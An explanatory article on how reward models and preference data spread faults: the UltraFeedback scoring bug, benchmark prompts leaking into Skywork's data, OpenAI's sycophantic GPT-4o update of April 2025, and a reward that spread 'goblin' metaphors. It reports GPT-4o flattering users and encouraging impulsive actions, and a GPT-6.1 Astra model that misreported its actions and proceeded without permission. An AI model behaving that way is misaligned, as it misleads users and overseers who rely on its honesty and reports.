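Building the reward model on the policy's lineage helped in the PPO experiment, but it also gives the two models a common source of bias. The experiment's nine tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and would probably not detect a shift towards agency or communion. A matched reward model could therefore improve all nine results while reinforcing a preference that no labeller expressed.

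Suppose a company's base model gives advice centred on relationships twice as often as advice centred on achievement, so 67% of the policy's advice is about relationships. The labellers have no preference between the two, but the reward model inherits the base model's bias and adds a bonus of 0.7 times $\beta$ to advice about relationships. By the formula for compounding bias, training multiplies the odds of such advice by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2. This raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1 and the share from 67% to 80%.

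The company then discards its labels, buys 50,000 new ones and trains a new reward model on the same base. If the new labels are also neutral but too few to remove the inherited bonus, a policy restarted from the base model again reaches 80%. A reward model with the opposite leaning would return the odds to 1 to 1, but if it came from another model family, it might be worse at teaching the policy anything else.

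A company could work around this limit by using different base models for training and auditing. It could train its policy against a reward model whose base model matches the policy's, then have people and a reward model from another family compare the new policy's answers with the old one's. The second reward model's lineage matters less because it never has to train the policy, and reward models with a different lineage from the policy did very well at picking answers in Malik and colleagues' tests. The second reward model would still miss any error that both families share, such as the preference for lists found in all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

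## Two public preference datasets reused with faults

Reward models built on different base models can still share errors if their developers used the same preference data. Public datasets can spread a fault widely, because anyone can download them and nobody keeps a full list of users. They are also easier to audit than a company's private data. People outside the original teams found faults in two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, and published enough detail for others to trace where the data had gone.

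### How AI scores became preference pairs

An AI model, not people, made the judgements in UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged the answers in two ways.

First, GPT-4 read all four answers to an instruction together and rated each from 1 to 5 on four aspects: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score of up to 10.

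Direct preference optimisation needs pairs of answers, not scores. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) converted the scores into pairs, a step called binarising, to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. For each instruction, they took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. They picked at random instead of always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer because they wanted more variety and a harder training task.

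Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, while Meta's much larger Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 6.86. The team published its pairs, so other developers could reuse them without repeating the conversion.

### How some of the worst answers came out on top

In November 2023, the data annotation company Argilla sorted the pairs by the score of the preferred answer and noticed that some of the top-scoring answers were poor. The error was obvious when Argilla compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques, because some answers with highly negative critiques had an overall score of 10.

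The Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) explained in a public bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, that a bug had turned scores of 1 or less into high ones, such as 10, 8 or 7.5. After checking a few hundred answers scored 10, dvsrepo found that most were useless according to their critiques.

Zephyr's pairing method made the bug more damaging. An answer with a false 10 will usually have the highest score of the four, so it becomes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is probably better. If the bug affects one answer in 100, the chance that at least one of an instruction's four answers has a false score is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 4%. Close to 4% of the pairs would then teach the policy to prefer a bad answer.

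A contributor to the bug report searched for the faulty records by running the critiques through a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 instructions had a top answer with a score of 10 and a critique that looked negative. For the 9,964 records in the highest-scoring group, the correlation between the score and the positivity of the critique was −0.60, so higher scores tended to go with harsher critiques.

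This check was itself unreliable. The classifier was 99% confident that one critique was positive, although the critique was a complaint that the answer contained no output. Argilla's estimate of roughly 2,000 suspect records, about 3% of the instructions, is therefore approximate.

Argilla reports that Zephyr's pairs used the overall score, the only score the bug affected, and it found the same mismatch in those pairs. Someone who read only the Zephyr paper might have thought that Zephyr was unaffected, because Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, which suggests an average of the four aspect ratings.

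The bug may have affected an earlier result from Cui and colleagues. They trained one reward model on the aspect ratings and another on the overall scores, adding the same public datasets to both. The two models were about equally accurate on three sets of human preferences, but on a fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on overall scores was 62.0% accurate and the one trained on aspect ratings 65.2%. They suggested that this was because aspect ratings are more precise and GPT-4 is more consistent when it sees all four answers together. The bug could be a third reason, if the scores they used already contained it.

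### Retraining without the overall scores

Argilla made new pairs using the average of the aspect ratings, without first repairing the overall scores. It then trained a model called Notus on these pairs, starting from the same SFT model as Zephyr and following the same recipe.

The new method changed the preferred answer for about 50% of the instructions. Suspect records made up about 3% of the data, so nearly all of the changes came from switching scoring methods. The 50% figure is therefore not the error rate, since two scoring methods can rank the same four answers differently even when both work as intended.

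| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval, share of wins against an older OpenAI model | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA, one of the seven | 57.45 | 54.37 |

In the bug report, dvsrepo wrote that avoiding the overall score made it possible to train a better model, but these results only weakly support this claim. Notus's lead on AlpacaEval is smaller than the uncertainty of 1.03 points that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's score. Argilla also changed the scoring method for every pair, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bug. Argilla left open which method would work better once the overall scores were repaired.

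The tests may also have been poor at detecting the fault. GPT-4 judges the answers in both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and also produced the scores in UltraFeedback. Lambert's newsletter post *RLHF progress* (Interconnects, 2023) suggests this could be a form of contamination that is hard to measure. A policy that learns GPT-4's preferences from the training data will do well when GPT-4 is the judge. Zephyr's scores alone would have given little reason to suspect its data, whereas Argilla found the bug by reading examples.

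### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback had a second fault, unrelated to the bug. To teach truthfulness, Cui and colleagues included every question from TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. That is a reasonable use of the questions, but a developer who trains on UltraFeedback can no longer use TruthfulQA as a fair test.

Several developers did so anyway. Interconnects notes that Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 2 models both had some of the best TruthfulQA scores for their class after training on UltraFeedback. The Tulu team had reused Zephyr's data and training settings.

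Researchers at the institute also told Argilla about the overlap, which it had not known about when it trained Notus. Argilla had therefore avoided one fault in UltraFeedback but passed on another. Its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* now warns that the TruthfulQA result is probably inaccurate.

People who use models derived from Notus may never see that warning. A saved copy of the model's page shows 9,312 downloads in a month, five fine-tuned versions, and ten models made by merging Notus with others.

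### Cleaned copies and later use

Argilla promised to leave the TruthfulQA questions out of future releases, and later published copies of UltraFeedback with "cleaned" in their names. A user of the data science site Kaggle converted one of these copies for a competition on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, and later added ties missing from an earlier version. The resulting dataset is titled *LLM Human Preference Data*, although the judgements come from GPT-4, according to its description.

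The name "UltraFeedback" can therefore refer to several versions of the data. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) followed Zephyr's setup and used the binarised pairs about eight months after Argilla's warning. Hugging Face, where the Zephyr team worked, may have corrected the pairs by then, but readers can't tell from a dataset name without a version number. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *UltraFeedback* offers the 1-to-5 ratings, which the bug did not affect.

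### A value choice in the labels

Even if every score were corrected, a binarised pair could still record only one winner when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined whether UltraFeedback's pairs favour helpfulness or safety. It says the binarised version is still widely used and names Zephyr and Tulu 3 among the models trained on preference data of this kind.

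The study used three scorers to judge 500 randomly chosen pairs. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, agreed with UltraFeedback's preferred answer 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A safety scorer, a part of ArmoRM trained on separate safety data, agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. The study concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular balance between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality. That is plausible, since safety was not one of the four aspects GPT-4 rated.

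The evidence is limited because a result of 45.2% on 500 pairs is only just outside the range that chance would usually produce. Many of the instructions also probably raise no safety question, and a safety scorer has little basis for choosing between two answers to a maths problem, for example.

The two general-purpose reward models are also less independent of UltraFeedback than they seem. The study describes Skywork's model as trained without UltraFeedback, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports using a public mixture called Preference 700K in the first stage of preparing its training data. That mixture includes UltraFeedback, according to the team's earlier paper, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Skywork's filters may have removed the UltraFeedback pairs, but ArmoRM's developers also trained on Preference 700K. Both reward models may therefore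 agree with UltraFeedback's labels partly because they learned from them.

### How test prompts reached Skywork's data

ArmoRM also connects UltraFeedback to the second dataset. The company Skywork built Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K by selecting 81,973 pairs from seven public datasets. Four of those datasets, from the Magpie series, supplied 59,539 of the pairs. ArmoRM had labelled these pairs by picking the best and worst of five answers. Some of UltraFeedback's preferences, and possibly some of its errors, could have reached Skywork's data through those labels.

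Skywork's team noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model higher than answers from larger models, so the team subtracted 0.1 or 0.05 from the weaker models' scores before selecting pairs. It did not look for the best size of correction.

Liu and colleagues used the resulting small dataset to train two reward models, which ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. The larger one, built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, scored 93.8. The same base model trained on the much bigger Preference 700K scored 88.1.

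The RewardBench team then warned Skywork that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Lambert, who led RewardBench, explained the likely cause in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, which he posted online as natolambert. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset published by Argilla.

The Magpie method makes a language model write both the user messages and the answers. Normally, a chatbot receives formatting that marks the start of a user's message, then the message itself. In Magpie, developers supply only the formatting, and the model continues with a message that a user might send. They then collect the model's answers to that message. Magpie Ultra's messages came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct.

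A model that has memorised some of its training prompts can reproduce them when it writes such messages. Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of the prompts that also appear in RewardBench, though the exact origin of each prompt is unknown. Meta could have taken them from popular training sets such as Alpaca rather than from the benchmark itself, because some RewardBench prompts came from an earlier test whose makers drew on those sets.

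The prompts then passed from Llama into Magpie Ultra, into Skywork's dataset, and finally into reward models at the top of RewardBench. This could happen without anyone copying the benchmark or intending to cheat. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected a Magpie dataset to be contaminated.

### Testing for shared word sequences

Lambert's script looks for runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words that appear in both a RewardBench prompt and a training prompt. For prompts $a$ and $b$, it calculates:

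$$O(a,b) = \sum_{g} c_a(g)\,c_b(g)$$

Here $g$ is any run of 7 to 13 words, and $c_a(g)$ and $c_b(g)$ count how often it occurs in each prompt. The script flags a training prompt if $O$ is above zero for any RewardBench prompt. Two identical 20-word prompts score 77, because they share 14 runs of seven words, 13 runs of eight words and so on, down to eight runs of 13 words. Two prompts that share only one seven-word phrase score 1, which is still enough for the script to flag the training prompt.

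The test can therefore flag harmless matches. Many unrelated coding questions might contain the phrase "complete the following function without changing its name". When Skywork later searched a larger dataset for shared runs of 13 words, about 23% of the matches were false alarms. The test can also miss reworded test questions, which may not share seven consecutive words with the originals.

The script found matches in Skywork's data for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, including 233 in a mathematics subset and 297 in coding subsets. Each of the six programming languages had 44 to 53 of the coding matches, so these may represent only about 50 separate problems.

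Liu and colleagues used the same script to compare several datasets:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Version 0.2, Skywork's corrected dataset, has 77,016 pairs, 4,957 fewer than the original 81,973. Skywork removed flagged pairs only from Magpie Ultra, so 445 flagged prompts from the other sources remained. These still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, about two-thirds as many as before the correction. Liu and colleagues judged the remaining matches probably harmless.

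Skywork's reward models scored slightly higher on RewardBench after retraining without the overlap. The smaller model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every flagged pair gave almost the same results. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that differed from RewardBench's, but they did not test this.

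Only the prompts overlapped. RewardBench tests which of two given answers a reward model prefers. Skywork's data paired the shared prompts with different answers, written by Llama and ranked by ArmoRM, so training on them did not directly reveal the correct choices.

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller reward model's score fell from 70.1 to 69.1 after the correction, and the larger one's rose from 70.5 to 71.2. There is strong evidence that test prompts entered the training data, but little sign that they raised the scores.

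### What versioning achieved

Skywork's original dataset had no version number. According to Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Skywork labeled it "v0.1" only after releasing version 0.2. Anyone who had already downloaded the dataset could not tell from its name that a later version might exist.

The new version labels still helped, because developers could see that the first version had a known problem and switch to the second. Lambert published another clean copy without the flagged pairs and marked models on the RewardBench leaderboard that were known to have used the contaminated data. The versioning also helped Skywork, whose next paper could state that the new work started from version 0.2.

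However, nobody could withdraw the reward models that other developers had already trained. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared the same base model, directly or indirectly, or used very similar training data. They do not say how many had used version 0.1. Some developers may have retrained their models, but neither Skywork nor Lambert could require it.

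Skywork's own first reward models also stayed in use. In July 2025, Wang ran one trained on version 0.1 of the dataset, and Liu and colleagues list both models in their 2025 comparison. It is unclear whether Skywork still offers that version for download.

Wang points out that a leaderboard flag can apply only to models whose training data is known, so it gives developers a reason to keep their data secret.

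### A probe of Skywork's second generation

Skywork's second generation has eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. They started from version 0.2, which human annotators and language models rechecked, and then trained a series of reward models to help choose more data.

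In the final stage, Liu and colleagues kept many pairs without rechecking them if the best reward model so far agreed with the existing label. A reward model's preferences could therefore influence the data used to train its successor, as in a direct feedback loop. To limit this, they trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a second filter.

They also released an experimental reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M. Its training data included some of the 14 million discarded pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources to verify these pairs thoroughly. The model still scored higher than every other open reward model in their comparison on all seven benchmarks, with scores of 97.8 on RewardBench and 86.5 on RewardBench 2.

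Wang found these results suspiciously good. The benchmarks don't correlate well, so a large improvement on all of them at once was surprising. Skywork had not released the training data, and the paper at that time included no test of whether the reward models were useful for training a policy. Wang has a professional interest in the question as first author on HelpSteer2, one of the public datasets Skywork used in version 0.1.

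Because the data was private, Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, a benchmark for judging which of two answers is correct. Its 154 knowledge questions all end with an unusual instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, for example as "KKKKK". The instruction doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted it from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers, then retested five Skywork reward models.

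| Reward model | Original accuracy | After the deletion | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, second generation, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second generation | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, second generation | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The 40M version lost more than twice as much accuracy as any other. It was the most accurate of the five before the deletion, but afterwards it did worse than the Llama model trained without the extra data. Wang concludes that it had overfitted to the format of these questions, learning to rely on something peculiar to the benchmark.

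Wang offers three possible explanations. Skywork may have selected data that happened to help on public benchmarks. Reworded benchmark questions may have slipped past the filters. Or the training data may have interacted with something Llama had already learned, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4 points higher on average than Qwen3 8B after training on the same pairs.

The probe is suggestive but small. It used 154 questions, so a drop of 13.6 points is 21 questions, compared with seven to nine for the other models. Wang says the design was not perfect and that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" benefited from training on benchmark data. The finding also concerns only the questions' format. The questions come from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which does not use the repeated-letter instruction, so the probe can't show whether the model had memorised their content.

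A later version of Skywork's paper addresses some of Wang's concerns, though it is not established whether Skywork replied to Wang directly. Liu and colleagues had originally removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, including in the answers, and used a language model to separate real matches from common phrases. They report that none of the new matches was real contamination. They also added a test of the reward models in RLHF. The paper seems to have appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 under a new title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

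These checks make it less likely that the training prompts contained the repeated-letter instruction. It is more than 13 words long, so the first filter should have removed any prompt with an exact copy. But a search for matching words can still miss a paraphrase, and the checks don't explain why the 40M version lost so much more accuracy than the others. If Skywork published the training pairs, outsiders could look for paraphrases and for the cause of the larger loss.

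Wang argues that the current system favours secrecy because others can find contamination in published training data, so developers who publish only the finished reward model are much less likely to face questions about it. Wang therefore proposes that leaderboards show whether each model's data is open, and that some benchmarks keep their test questions private. Training the same policy with each reward model and comparing the resulting policies would be more expensive but much harder to game.

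## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward can encourage bad behaviour even when the data is labelled correctly. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had each looked useful individually. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's explanation is a rare public account of how adding a reward signal can change the effect of an existing one.

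OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained the incident in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second and longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost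 touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How the update changed the reward

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the incident. For each update, engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them in a single model. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

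The April update changed the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

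OpenAI called this an early assessment. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, less tentatively, that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the signal caused.

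The two posts also don't make clear whether the signal was new. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it calls the April signal "additional". Both statements could be true if earlier versions used the ratings differently, for example to select training examples.

### How a small change in weights can reverse a preference

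An invented example shows how an unchanged signal can lose its influence. Suppose the total reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted sum of two scores:

$$R(y) = w_{\text{old}}\,r_{\text{old}}(y) + w_{\text{new}}\,r_{\text{new}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}$ is the score from the existing signal, $r_{\text{new}}$ is the score from user ratings, and the two weights $w$ add up to 1. For example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy produces an honest answer and a flattering one.

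| Answer | Old signal | New signal | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer with the first pair of weights and the flattering answer with the second. The result flips when the new signal's weight passes about 0.36, because its 0.7-point margin for flattery then outweighs the old signal's 0.4-point margin for honesty. An audit of the old signal would find nothing wrong, since that signal still ranks the two answers correctly and by the same margin.

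As with the KL penalty, retraining the new signal can shift the balance even when the weights stay fixed, if it widens the gaps between the signal's scores.

Testing each change separately may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the company keeps the old signal's weight at 0.7 and tries two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3 and the same bias toward flattery. The honest answer wins by 0.07 points when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.14 when both are added.

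This is an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described in other machine-learning systems. A reward component that passed an audit in one run may need another audit when a team adds a second component, even if the first component's weights and code haven't changed. Ten optional changes allow 1,023 combinations, too many to train and test. But a team can test the combination it intends to release, then remove changes one at a time if the result is bad.

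OpenAI did test the combined model before release. What it lacked was a test for the behaviour that its primary signal had been restraining.

### The checks before release

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The one that OpenAI chose came to be known inside the company as HH. The main checks were as follows:

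| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testing | Staff conversations with the model, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
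| A/B tests | Comparison of versions among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B tests had an important weakness because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. Users' liking for flattery could therefore raise both the test results and the reward. The tests also measured how people used the product. Four employees told the Times that people were more likely to return to HH every day, but this doesn't show whether the answers were good for them.

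OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress and did not block releases based on them. It had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet added this work to the process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

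Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The discussion may never have entered the formal test results, but their account suggests that at least some staff had identified the problem as sycophancy.

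OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

### The version that OpenAI restored

Rolling back the update did not eliminate the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

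If the ratings signal was new in April, it can't explain GG's behaviour. Another component must have contributed, and OpenAI may have used it in both updates. This is an inference from the dates, since OpenAI has not explained why GG was sycophantic. The choice also shows a practical limit of rollback. A checkpoint contains everything the model has learned, so OpenAI could not restore the older personality without also restoring weaker skills.

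### Promised changes

The second post set out changes to how OpenAI would approve and announce updates:

- Reviewers would approve a model's behaviour before every launch and could block it over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process, and OpenAI would improve its other offline tests and A/B tests.
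- Impressions from hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the first post, OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback, and to let people choose between several default personalities.

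### Evidence of follow-through in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI soon started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published that August, describes a sycophancy score used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

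These are large improvements, but OpenAI does not say whether the scorer used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the results could overstate the real change, because the policy may have learned to satisfy that particular scorer. OpenAI also added the new signal to the others in the total reward, so its effect depends on their weights too.

OpenAI has also documented some smaller updates. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model from August and October 2025 and introduces a test for emotional reliance, one of the subjects previously confined to research. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, also gives results for emotional reliance. It has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare the new models with earlier ones on the behaviour that prompted the promises.

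There is mixed evidence that poor test results now block releases. The clearest case in favour is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the launch because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI had promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch.

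The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI links these tests to Astra's hacking ability and to a separate security incident, so they are not clear evidence that the company was carrying out its 2025 promises.

The August 2026 update suggests the opposite. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of messages from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the share of violations tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Live tests may be more realistic, but in 2025 OpenAI had committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. However, the new model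 did better than the May 2026 version, which had scored 85.2%, and OpenAI published the decline.

OpenAI now lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, as it promised. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also considered how much users liked GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave long-term satisfaction more weight in training or how often it has used the alpha phase.

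User feedback and engagement remained important to OpenAI. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which model will answer, and OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included users' preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman also called for "better use of user signals". Both reports describe continuing pressure to train on what users like, but neither shows that OpenAI restored the April reward signal.

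### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI said the primary signal "had been" restraining sycophancy, which implies that some form of that signal existed before the April update. The company has not said whether the signal came from a learned reward model, a set of rules or an AI judge, or whether it reused the same version unchanged. It has not identified the other reward signals, preference datasets or reward code that came from earlier runs, or published the weights before or after the update. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the change resembled the shift from 0.3 to 0.4 in the invented example.

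OpenAI also has not said whether it withdrew the ratings signal, reduced its weight or corrected it. It is also unclear what happened to the data collected while the sycophantic model was in use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and some of them presumably gave a thumbs-up to its flattering answers. If OpenAI kept those ratings for later training, or used the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, restoring the previous model would not have removed them from the training data.

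## How a reward for one ChatGPT personality affected later GPT-5 models

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but a later fault in ChatGPT's rewards lasted for months and affected several models, partly because its effects seemed harmless. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for only one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

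### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier, and that the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time.

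The 175% rise in the use of "goblin" may not have been alarming. OpenAI has not published the absolute rates, but if the word had previously appeared in one response in 10,000, the rise would bring it to 2.75 in 10,000, and most users would never see it. OpenAI says it usually finds a fault and links it to a specific change when a test score falls or a training metric jumps, but neither happened with this habit.

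OpenAI and its users noticed an even bigger rise in references to these creatures with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI investigated again and found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt that described ChatGPT as a playful mentor and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

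### How strongly the habit was tied to one personality

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. But the figure doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

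PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports how mentions of "goblin" changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. GPT-5.2 was the natural comparison because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
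| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The 3,881% rise, a 40-fold increase, suggests that Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses. This rough estimate assumes that the percentages refer to mentions per response, that the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4, and that the other personalities together rose by the same 64% as Default. If OpenAI used the same Nerdy prompt with both models, the prompt alone cannot explain the larger gap under GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was amplifying the habit of mentioning goblins.

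### Comparing answers to the same task

To find the source, OpenAI examined outputs that its models had generated during reinforcement learning, with help from its coding agent, Codex. The audit worked as follows:

1. Take the outputs for one task and separate those that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that don't.
2. Compare the scores that each reward signal gave to the two groups.
3. Repeat the comparison across many tasks and datasets, and look for a signal that consistently gives higher scores to outputs with the creature words.

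Comparing outputs for the same task matters because a fantasy story will mention goblins more often than an answer to a tax question, and may also score higher for playfulness. Pooling the two tasks would make the word "goblin" appear to raise the reward even if it had no effect.

OpenAI doesn't give a formula, but the simplest measure of the difference, or uplift, would be:

$$u_{k,d} = \bar r_{k,d}^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_{k,d}^{\,\text{without}}$$

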